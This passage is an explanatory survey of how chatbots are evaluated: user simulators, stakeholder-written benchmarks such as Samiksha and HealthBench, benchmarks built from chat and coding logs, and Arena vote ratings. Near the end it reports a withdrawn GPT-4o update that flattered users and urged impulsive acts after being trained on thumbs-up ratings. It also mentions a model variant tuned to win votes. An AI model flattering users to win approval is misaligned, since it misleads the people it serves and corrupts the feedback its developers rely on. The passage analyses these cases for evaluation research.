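The simulator ranked one of the 14 systems from 2023 tenth, while the assessors ranked it third. Among the six systems closest in quality, it put about 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the assessors (τ = 0.33), compared with 7 or 8 expected by chance. Agreement was higher for the six closest systems from 2024 (τ = 0.87). A relevance judge with no simulated personality matched the assessors about as well as the simulated user did, so the agreement seems to come from the model's skill at judging search results rather than its resemblance to a person.

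The ranking used to check a simulator can also make it look better than it is. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a test that compares a simulator's ranking of agents with one based on real users' reactions. In the paper's own application of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels both the simulated and the real users' reactions. If it mislabels some reactions in the same way each time, the two rankings could agree more than they should.

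### When to bring in people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. How many conversations this takes depends on how close the agents are. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂, then for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level, a tester needs roughly

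n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations with each agent. For success rates of 60 and 75 percent, that is about 150. For 60 and 65 percent, it is about 1,500.

Tests with people need the fewest conversations where the simulator was already likely to be right, while a close contest needs about 3,000 in total. Even that may be affordable when the task is short. The Oxford team paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for 2,400 completed scenarios, although the doctors' time and the platform cost extra. A housing company could run a similar test of letter writing with people acting as tenants. It would first have to decide what counts as a good letter, and the tenants might disagree.

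## Letting the people affected set the goals and criteria

A tenant may judge a letter drafted by a chatbot by whether her boiler works by Friday. The housing company that runs the chatbot may care more about whether she stops calling its office, and a tenants' union may want every letter to cite the landlord's legal duties. All three are stakeholders, meaning people or groups that use a system, are affected by it or are responsible for its use.

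The people affected can shape a benchmark in three ways. They can choose what it tests, for example whether it covers rent arrears as well as repairs. They can write the requests or pick which ones to include. They can also set the criteria for a good answer or grade the answers themselves. These choices roughly match the need, the expression and satisfaction, so if a group controls only one of them, the benchmark may still get the other two wrong.

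### Samiksha

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tried to involve people at all three points. They work at Microsoft Research India; Karya, which pays people in poorer communities for data work; and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which wants the public to have more say over AI. Their benchmark, Samiksha, covers health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

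The researchers began by interviewing five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed a chatbot. One said a chatbot could help people who feel ashamed to ask about sexual health, or who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. The researchers drew up eight topics from the interviews, including maternal health, care of older relatives and access to healthcare, and added a ninth for everything else.

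Fifteen paid data workers, five for each language, then wrote questions they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They produced 810, or 30 for each topic in each language. Among them were these:

- A woman who had a Caesarean six years ago wants a vaginal birth this time and asks about the difficulties.
- Someone has heard that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asks if this is true.
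- The older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The writer asks what to do.
- Someone with diabetes doesn't feel like taking medication and asks how to control it without.

A medical exam might ask when breastfeeding should start. The third writer also has to deal with two groups of people who both expect her to obey them, and a correct answer to that question might not help her.

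Three models answered all 810 questions: Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also helped write the questions, graded each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, completeness without waffle, and accuracy as far as a non-expert could tell. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, used as LLM judges, did the same grading.

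The researchers deliberately wrote no reference answers, because good ones would have taken a lot of expert time and they feared that a single official answer would bring back the institutional bias they wanted to avoid. As a result, nobody doing the scoring can reliably tell whether an answer is medically right, for example about whether papaya leaves help with dengue, another of the questions. The data workers know better than any doctor whether they can understand an answer and act on it, but they found accuracy hard to judge. Hamna and colleagues accept that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

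### People and LLM judges as graders

On the four criteria, people and LLM judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. But in paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. As a judge, Sarvam-M could have favoured its own answers, but it gave Qwen3 the highest win rate.

The LLM judges' scores were very stable, but they bunched near the top of the scale. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was about 0.07 for the LLM judges and 0.27 for people. A judge that gives almost every answer nearly full marks can still show which of two models is better on average, but it does little to identify mediocre answers. Across individual answers, the LLM judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with people's.

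Hamna and colleagues conclude that people noticed missing information, subtle errors and awkward language that the LLM judges overlooked. That probably explains part of the gap between people's scores and the judges' scores. But people's scores would also spread out if some raters were stricter than others or were guessing, and noisy ratings correlate weakly even with a perfect judge's scores. Measuring how well raters agree on the same answers would show how much of the gap is noise.

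One of the organisations' main wishes was for a chatbot to start by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out, and to consider the user's family and social situation. Samiksha tests single replies, so the researchers condensed this advice into the four general criteria, none of which rewards asking a question. A model that asked the first woman why she had needed a Caesarean would probably lose marks on completeness.

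### How HealthBench turns a rubric into a score

OpenAI's HealthBench gives doctors control of the criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, and that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI produced the simulated conversations partly by generating them synthetically and partly by having people try to get models to make mistakes.

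Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A grading model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's chatbot. It did badly on an example in which a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint won't stop bleeding and the patient's blood pressure is falling.

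| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues raise to zero. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call the intensive care team, it would have gained 20 points and scored 17/25, or 0.68. The physicians in effect decided that this one sentence mattered more than the rest of the treatment advice. Most people would agree here, but the weights are still value judgements. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics automatically from medical guidelines, criticises HealthBench's physicians for weighting their criteria without a transparent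 rationale.

The scoring also tends to favour long replies, because each extra piece of advice may earn points and loses them only if it triggers a negative criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, the later version built from clinicians' own queries, adjusts its scores for length.

Physicians who write criteria separately can also contradict each other. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for good first-aid instructions. Another gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice.

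### How far physicians agree

OpenAI also published 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In most cases two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They said "met" 77 percent of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35 percent, of cases. The physicians disagreed less often than that, but not by a wide margin.

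Most of the variation in the physicians' judgements, 81.8 percent, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, for only 2.4 percent. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the ones in between.

HealthBench's physicians were more likely to disagree when requests were vague. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for a conversation with no uncertainty. Uncertainty in the medicine itself hardly changed the odds. Criteria about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0 percent, so the physicians often differ on the Indian organisations' first wish, that a chatbot should ask before it answers. Filling the gaps in the requests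 would make them less realistic, and it wouldn't remove most disagreement, because missing information explains only about 3 percent of the variation in it.

A developer can't fix this by improving the LLM judge. HealthBench's grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, which was 55 to 75 percent of the time.

### Whose goals the physicians represent

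Kenyan researchers have criticised HealthBench for relying on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence, neglecting tropical diseases and making Western assumptions about medicine. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises their critique and notes that they proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but didn't run it.

The complaint that physicians' criteria are just personal opinions looks weaker for HealthBench Professional. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with some manual checks, to compare the benchmark's criteria with medical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89 percent) had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one.

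Medical guidelines, hospitals and emergency numbers differ between countries. In one HealthBench conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a user describes sudden chest pain. Hisada and colleagues gave a Japanese translation to Claude Opus 5.5, which advised the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, partly because it didn't give a Brazilian emergency number. It scored 0.84 under a rubric that Japanese physicians had revised. Of the 54 replies to this conversation that the team collected from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, and 48 met the revised one.

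Localising a rubric in this way changes which doctors decide, but patients still have no say. For the person with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking medication, a physician could reasonably write a criterion that rewards a reply for explaining why the medication matters. But the person asked for another way to manage the disease, and might give the highest mark to a reply about diet that never mentions medication. The case for siding with the physician is strong, since the patient could come to serious harm. Still, neither a larger panel of doctors nor better guidelines would settle whose goal should count.

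### People who choose models for their work

Some stakeholders never type a request but decide which model a hospital or company will use and must answer for the result. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy.

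All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but low scores influenced them more than high ones. A low score could rule a model out, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project. Outside research, a high score was rarely enough to get a model chosen. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor guide to which of two people is healthier.

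Many of the product and policy staff were building their own tests because public ones didn't match their uses. One worked on safety features at a company that defined safety by its own policy, so no public benchmark could measure it. Another let subject experts edit a grading rubric and immediately see how the grades changed, which gave the experts more control than a single interview would.

The sample was small and mostly male, and the researchers recruited some participants through other participants. Models have also changed a lot since 2024. The interviews are still useful as history because they show that people with money and staff had already started replacing public benchmarks with their own tests. A village health organisation that is also dissatisfied with public benchmarks usually can't afford to develop its own tests.

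### Weval

*Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), gives the example of a doctor in Mumbai whose chatbot blames a well-nourished patient's joint pain on malnutrition. CIP built Weval, a free platform, for people like this doctor, who could describe such cases and list what a good answer should contain. Weval would then run the test on the most popular models. CIP hopes that hundreds of these tests together will reveal failures that AI companies can't dismiss as rare exceptions. According to CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, the existing tests cover subjects such as mental health safety and regional legal reasoning, and Weval combines the results into overall leaderboards.

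Moira Whelan and Jesper Frant's guest essay for CIP, *AI Models Know What Women, Peace and Security Is* (2026), describes a benchmark that their organisation, Our Secure Future, built on Weval. The benchmark tests whether models apply the principles of Women, Peace and Security, an international agenda on women's role in preventing and ending wars. Whelan and Frant say that models know about the agenda but don't bring it up unprompted.

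Someone planning a peacekeeping mission may well need a model that brings up women's safety without being asked, while someone who wants a three-line summary of a ceasefire may regard that as padding. Our Secure Future has set a public goal for AI systems, and a benchmark can legitimately measure whether they meet it, but meeting that goal is different from giving users what they asked for.

Weval also depends on who volunteers. Fields where experts have spare time or a cause to promote will probably get more tests than others. Whoever runs an overall leaderboard then has to decide how much each test counts, so they still make an important choice on everyone's behalf.

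### Small panels and invented questions

Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36. Eleven were women, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. No older person wrote any of the questions about caring for older people. Even a random panel of five per language would miss many concerns. If one Kannada speaker in ten has a particular worry, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five shares it.

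How much the panel's small size matters depends on what the panel is for. One person can point out that a benchmark omits a problem such as a gynaecologist telling a patient's mother everything, which appears in Samiksha's example questions, but fifteen people can't show how common that problem is. The civil-society organisations partly make up for the small panel because they hear from many more people, though they told the researchers that they were no substitute for users. HealthBench had a much larger panel of physicians, but they don't represent patients either.

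Questions written for pay also differ from the questions real users ask. The workers saw example questions for each topic, and one about a snakebite led several to write about rat bites. Coordinators told them to include enough context, which real users often leave out. Their questions tended to be calm requests for information, and few were about urgent problems.

The researchers took 260 real requests from the organisations' chatbot logs and had the workers adapt them into all three languages. One was "Tell me about implants", and another asked which vaccines are given along with "Penta". Many relied on earlier messages or referred to local schemes and medicines, so the team left all 260 out of the evaluation. This made the grading fairer but removed the requests that best represented how people express their needs, a trade-off that coding benchmarks also face.

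Commissioned questions, unlike logs, can represent people who don't use the chatbot yet. One organisation said its chatbot had failed to catch on because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Its logs would contain few of those workers' questions. A benchmark could use commissioned questions to find missing topics and logged ones to get the wording right.

### When groups want different things

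The five organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring reply, even if it was slightly too optimistic, as long as it directed the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. Organisations also reported that community health workers tended to prefer short answers, while patients and carers liked longer, more comforting ones. The researchers combined these preferences into one rubric.

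Averaging can hide such a conflict. Suppose health workers rank three models A, B, C, patients rank them B, C, A, and carers rank them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. If the groups are the same size, each model wins exactly half of its paired comparisons, so a table of win rates would make the models look equally good even though every group has a favourite and a least favourite.

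Benchmark makers can publish a separate score for each group. A clinic choosing a chatbot for its staff would use the health workers' scores, and a public helpline would use the patients'. Separate scores don't settle the choice when everyone has to share one system. Someone then has to decide whose wishes come first, though the published scores at least show which groups the chosen system serves less well.

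Results from separate communities are also hard to compare. If Malayalam speakers give a model lower marks than Hindi speakers do, its Malayalam may be worse or the raters may be stricter. One remedy from educational testing is to have every panel of raters grade the same set of answers to estimate how strict each panel is. A developer who only wants to know which model does best in each language can instead rank the models within each panel.

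### Consultation without control

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that comparability should not come first. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used "powerlessness" to describe the position of people who take part in an activity without authority over its terms. Data workers, for example, label answers as right or wrong, but they follow strict instructions and need the pay, so their labels tend to reflect the client's views.

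The argument also applies to what gets built, because developers spend money on improvements that a popular benchmark will measure. Collecting data from poorly covered regions costs money and doesn't raise a score that leaves those regions out. The people missing from the benchmark may therefore get worse systems, as well as worse information about those systems. A shared standard is convenient for the companies that compete on it, but some of its disadvantages fall on people who had no say in it. *The Benchmark Trap* calls this an avoidable injustice, because the well-funded laboratories behind the most popular benchmarks could change them. It argues for local tests that communities lead and benefit from, and for regulators to provide places where people can contest the results.

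By this standard, Samiksha is mostly consultation. The organisations gave their time without pay, and the workers received 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation task. The researchers chose the models and wrote the final criteria. For later rounds, they plan to pay the organisations and invite them to review the topics, questions and rubric. That would be an improvement, although being invited to review these wouldn't give the organisations the right to reject them.

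The argument about power gives people a good claim to choose the goals of a system that affects them, whether or not their involvement makes the scores more accurate. It doesn't show that the criteria they choose will measure progress towards those goals, so their criteria need the same evidence of validity as anyone else's. The tenants' union might decide that good letters are firm, and build a benchmark of firmness that its members fully control. If landlords respond faster to friendly letters, the letters that score highest would get tenants slower responses.

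### Do stakeholders' criteria change the ranking?

Hisada and colleagues come closest to testing this. They scored 18 models on the machine-translated version of HealthBench and on the version revised by Japanese physicians. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.817, which means 14 of the 153 pairs of models changed order. The top two and bottom three models kept their ranks. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from fourth to third, overtaking Weblab-MedLLM, a model with extra training on Japanese medical material.

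The new criteria may not have caused all 14 changes. In 35 of the 79 cases, the team had also revised the conversation, so the models were answering a different request. Models with similar scores can also swap places by chance. In the other 44 cases, only the rubric differed, and the team graded the same replies with both versions. The verdict changed on 17.7 percent of the reworded criteria and 7.3 percent of the unchanged ones. Many of these changes in verdict cancelled out in the averages.

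A Japanese hospital could therefore have used the translated test to find the best two models, but not to check whether their advice about ambulances was acceptable. Physicians revised the criteria, mostly working from GPT-5.5's drafts. Specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7 percent of the criteria and rewrote 4.4 percent from scratch. Patients might have made more changes, or different ones.

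In Samiksha, the order of the top two models depended on whether people or GPT-4o compared the answers. This is evidence that the choice of grader can matter, but the comparison covered only three models, and the people and GPT-4o weren't using competing criteria.

None of these studies tested whether stakeholders' criteria predict users' satisfaction better than a developer's criteria do. The Google trial on preparing for doctors' appointments gives some reason to expect a difference. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations were not significantly correlated with patients' ratings, so a rubric based on one group's judgement might predict the other's poorly.

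The housing company could run the missing test itself. Tenants would write one rubric and managers another, and graders would score the same few hundred letters with both. The company would then record which letters tenants chose to send, how satisfied they were a month later, and whether the landlord booked a repair. If the managers' rubric predicted repairs better, the tenants would still have a claim to decide what the chatbot is for, but it would make sense for them to use the managers' criteria to grade its letters.

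## Using observed behaviour: requests, reactions and outcomes

The housing company's test would depend on what tenants and landlords do. A company that runs a chatbot already stores some of this behaviour, including the requests people type and reactions such as a thumbs-up, and it can sometimes find out what happened afterwards. A tester can turn the requests into test items, use the reactions as scores, and use the outcomes to check whether the scores predicted anything that mattered. Real behaviour can still mislead, for example when a tenant gives a letter a thumbs-up before the landlord has read it.

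### Turning chat logs into a test

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench*, an early benchmark of this kind, from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with GPT models. WildChat's users got free access to the models in return for sharing what they typed. The team dropped conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns, and requests under 10 tokens or over 3,000. They then removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device.

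Keeping one conversation per device matters because a few people can dominate a log. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that story writing was the most common task in a plain sample of WildChat, but explanations were the most common in a sample with one conversation per internet address.

Three language models then rated how hard each request was, and Lin and colleagues removed those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest and had people remove the nonsensical ones, which left 1,024. Removing the easy requests makes the benchmark better at separating strong models but less representative of what people ask. The team kept the mix of subjects close to the original, but the easy requests within each subject are still missing.

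A log also has no answer key, so GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each request, and people reviewed the checklists. One user had asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay on the G20 summit with more than 1,200 words and some ancient Indian history, and the checklist had a question for each of these requirements. GPT-4-Turbo then used the checklist to score each answer from 1 to 10. This works well when users spell out what they want. If the tenant asked a model to "make this shorter", the models drafting the checklist would have to guess that she needs to keep her dates.

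### CursorBench and REAP

Coding logs come closer to recording a correct answer, because a company can see which code the developer kept. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain) explains that the company uses these pairs of requests and solutions to build a benchmark, CursorBench. Many of the pairs come from Cursor's own engineers.

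The requests are deliberately short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional page about Cursor, describes one task in which the user pastes in an error report and adds only the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the model should notice. Cursor replaces the tasks every few months and has gradually added planning, code review and long investigations to the original edits and bug fixes. In Cursor's published results for version 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon came first with 65.4 percent, at an average cost of $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.3 percent at its highest setting, at an average cost of $48.11.

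Meta's method, described in *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), is more fully documented. It starts with conversations in which a developer sent a single message and later merged code the assistant had written. It then undoes that change in Meta's current code, gives a new agent the developer's exact words, and runs tests on the result.

Most of the work in REAP is choosing the requests and the tests. REAP drops requests that name a specific code change, such as D123, because an agent could look up the change and copy the solution. A language model sorts the remaining requests into 17 types and discards those that tests can't check, such as requests for explanations or changes to a page's appearance. A second model removes tests unrelated to the changed code. REAP then runs the remaining tests three times on the code without the change and keeps those that fail on the third run.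 It ignores the first two runs because Meta's test machines often fail at first for unrelated reasons.

Tens of thousands of code changes yielded 132 tasks, on which five models scored between 42.9 and 58.2 percent. In a check on 100 requests, the classifications of the model used to sort requests differed from the human verdict on 13. In ten of these, the model would have discarded a testable request, such as "Can you add some logs".

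The method also over-represents requests that already went well. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes ambiguous requests and conversations that never led to merged code. Suppose developers make 600 easy requests and 400 hard ones, and the old assistant succeeds on 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. If only the successes lead to merged code, the benchmark will contain 540 easy requests and 80 hard ones, so the share of hard requests falls from 40 to 13 percent. A new model that solves 95 percent of easy requests and 60 percent of hard ones would score about 90 percent on the benchmark but satisfy 81 percent of the original requests.

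CursorBench also starts from finished code, so it probably shares this bias. The scores show that neither benchmark is easy despite the bias, perhaps because developers often repaired the assistant's code before keeping it.

OpenAI found with SWE-bench that tests developers wrote for one specific change can reject other good solutions. Cursor avoids this by having AI agents grade the work, but Jain doesn't report how often those graders are right.

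### What developers add later

Jha and colleagues used only single-message conversations, which leave out requirements that developers think of along the way. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to include these requirements in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*. They took 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, and used language models to group the conversations and code changes that served the same goal. A model then wrote a single task description for each group, including every requirement that still applied at the end.

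The benchmark contains 242 tasks. In 87.6 percent of tasks in this benchmark and a smaller private one, at least one requirement came from a message after the first. For tasks that ran over several sessions, a description written from the first message alone covered 26 percent of the requirements, while one written from all the available material covered 75 percent.

Lu and colleagues preserve what developers needed but replace their wording with descriptions that average 374 words, so an agent that does well on them may still struggle with a request as short as "fix". Jha and colleagues keep the developers' exact words but leave out the needs that emerged later. A company could use both kinds of task and report the scores separately.

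More than half of the original code changes came with no changes to the tests, so Lu and colleagues had a model write new tests and revise them after seeing another model's attempt at the task. On 30 tasks where this led to changes, GPT-6 Astra judged which of the submitted patches were correct. The revision reduced the share of one model's correct patches that the tests rejected from 68 to 34 percent, but the share of incorrect patches that passed rose from 8 to 24 percent. The tests for these tasks had needed fixing, so the error rates may be lower elsewhere. Still, the top score of 39.3 percent, by Kimi K3, may understate how often the best agent solves a task.

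### Privacy and closed data

People put private information into chatbots, and removing it is difficult. The WildChat team had already run a program to delete personal details from the conversations it collected. Mireshghallah and colleagues then ran a commercial detector on the cleaned conversations and found possible personal details in more than 70 percent of the queries they sampled. Many of these were harmless, such as the names of fictional characters or bits of code wrongly flagged as web addresses. But they also found a real passport number and access tokens for other services. Almost 15 percent of the queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a search for names and numbers doesn't pick up.

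Deleting identifying details from a real request can make it useless as a test item. A tenant's letter without names, addresses or dates might be safe to publish, but nobody could use it to test whether a model keeps the dates. Replacing the real details with invented ones would preserve the task, although a neighbour might still recognise an unusual story.

Neither Jain nor Jha and colleagues describe a step for removing personal data. Keeping the tasks inside the company limits who can read them and makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are fair. Jha and colleagues publish their sorting instructions and annotation rules, so another company could repeat the method on its own data but could not reproduce Meta's scores.

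People type different things when their prompts may be published. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots. Because the site may publish any prompt, users are reluctant to enter confidential or work-related requests, and few prompts concern law, healthcare or company decisions. The site also doesn't collect users' age or profession, so researchers can't correct for who is missing.

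### Requests that people never make

Even a complete and private log contains only what people thought worth asking. Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report suggests how much this could matter. On a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In conversations on Claude.ai, its success rate fell to half only for tasks that take a person about 19 hours.

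Anthropic suggests two reasons: users can break a big job into steps and correct mistakes, and they bring tasks they expect to work. The comparison can't separate these two effects. It also relies on Claude's judgements of whether each conversation succeeded and how long a person would have needed. But users' choice of tasks could, by itself, make a model look much better in a log than on a fixed set of tasks.

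Selection also changes over time. Anthropic (2026) reports that the most experienced users bring Claude more tasks that require higher education and fewer personal ones. If a company updates its benchmark with tasks from its logs, the new tasks may be harder because users have learned what the model can do. A newer model could then score lower on the new tasks than its predecessor did on the old ones and still be the better model. Running both models on both sets of tasks would show whether it is.

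If tenants assume that the chatbot can't read a photographed lease, the company can't tell from its logs how many would like it to. It has to ask them, or commission questions as Samiksha did.

### How votes become a ranking

Scoring models by people's reactions requires no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Unlike in a medical exam or coding test, the person who made the request also judges the answers.

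The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model has a single rating R, and the probability that voters prefer A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64 percent, of the votes. In practice, the ratings are estimated from the votes. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate is that A's rating is 100 points higher. If B also beats a third model, C, in 64 percent of votes, C's rating is 1,100, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time.

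This prediction can be wrong because the formula assumes that one number captures how much people like a model. Suppose health workers, patients and carers have the circular preferences described earlier, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The formula then gives all three models the same rating, even though every pair has a clear winner.

A vote also shows only which answer the voter preferred, not whether either was good enough. Voters can prefer an answer for its style. Surge AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in careful human grading, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them, though a disagreement doesn't prove the voter wrong. Its clearest example is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard, which answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

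Other benchmark makers have used these ratings to validate their own scores. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between WildBench scores and Arena ratings among top models. Some of that agreement could come from a shared bias towards long, impressive answers. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in WildBench's paired comparisons by counting a slight win as a tie when the winning answer was much longer.

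### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) accuses the site of letting a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of their chosen version. It reports that one provider tested 27 versions. The analysis covered 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Cohere, an AI developer that took part in the research, competes with the companies that benefited.

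Choosing the best of several scores breaks the assumption that a rating comes from an unbiased sample of votes. Imagine ten identical versions, each with 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose ratings are known. The standard error of each rating is

400 / (ln 10 × √(2,000 × 0.25)) ≈ 8 points.

The best of ten such scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, or 12 points, purely by luck.

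In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. With 2,000 votes per version, most of that gain would have to come from versions that voters really do like more, because luck would produce a gain that large only with far fewer votes. The researchers also submitted their own models to the site and found that private variants could gain an advantage even when identical or almost identical.

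LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive after the release. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to say explicitly that every developer may test several versions. According to The Decoder, LMArena disputes that submitting more versions automatically gives an advantage, and says that the study contains factual errors.

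Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the benefit of picking, from many attempts, the version that best suits the site's voters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the site's first response missed this point and that the policy encourages developers to game the ranking. A developer who chooses the version people like most may have made a better product, but readers who don't know how many versions it tried can't tell how much the result depends on this particular group of voters. Publishing every version's score would help readers judge this.

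### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Relying on users' reactions becomes riskier when a developer trains on them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

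OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree.

OpenAI released the new version after standard evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The live trial didn't provide independent evidence, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the model had learned to get.

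Suppose the tenant pastes in a furious email to her landlord and the chatbot calls it powerful. She gives the chatbot's reply a thumbs-up and sends the email, and her landlord stops answering. The rating accurately records how she felt when she clicked, but the developer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the chatbot helped.

### Why choices and values diverge

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens on a media platform when this inference fails. In its model, a user has an impulsive side that keeps going if the next item is tempting, and a reflective side that weighs lasting value against other uses of the time.

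As a simplified example, suppose that the time it takes to view one item would be worth 1 point if spent elsewhere. On a good feed, a person views 10 items worth 3 points each, so the net benefit is 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. On a tempting feed, the same person views 40 items worth 0.8 points each, so the net benefit is 40 × (0.8 − 1) = −8. A platform that measures only how long people stay will choose the tempting feed.

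This problem arises in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model even though they assume that the platform's only aim is to benefit its users. More engagement can be a good sign if the company got it by making the content better, but the engagement data don't show whether it did. In the model, engagement can even rise steadily until users suddenly quit because they decide, on reflection, that the platform isn't worth opening at all.

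Someone voting on two chatbot answers has to stop and compare them, so impulse probably matters less than it does in an endless feed. But the rating can still be wrong, because the voter judges before seeing any consequences and because flattery is pleasant to read.

One response is to treat value as a construct and combine several behaviours to measure it. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt (2021) did this for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They gave a special role to clicks on "See less often", because someone who clicks that almost certainly doesn't value the post. These clicks are rare, so the researchers used a statistical model to infer how likes, replies and other common behaviours relate to value.

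Another response is to ask users what they prefer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm, which ranked tweets by expected engagement, showed people tweets with more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said they did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

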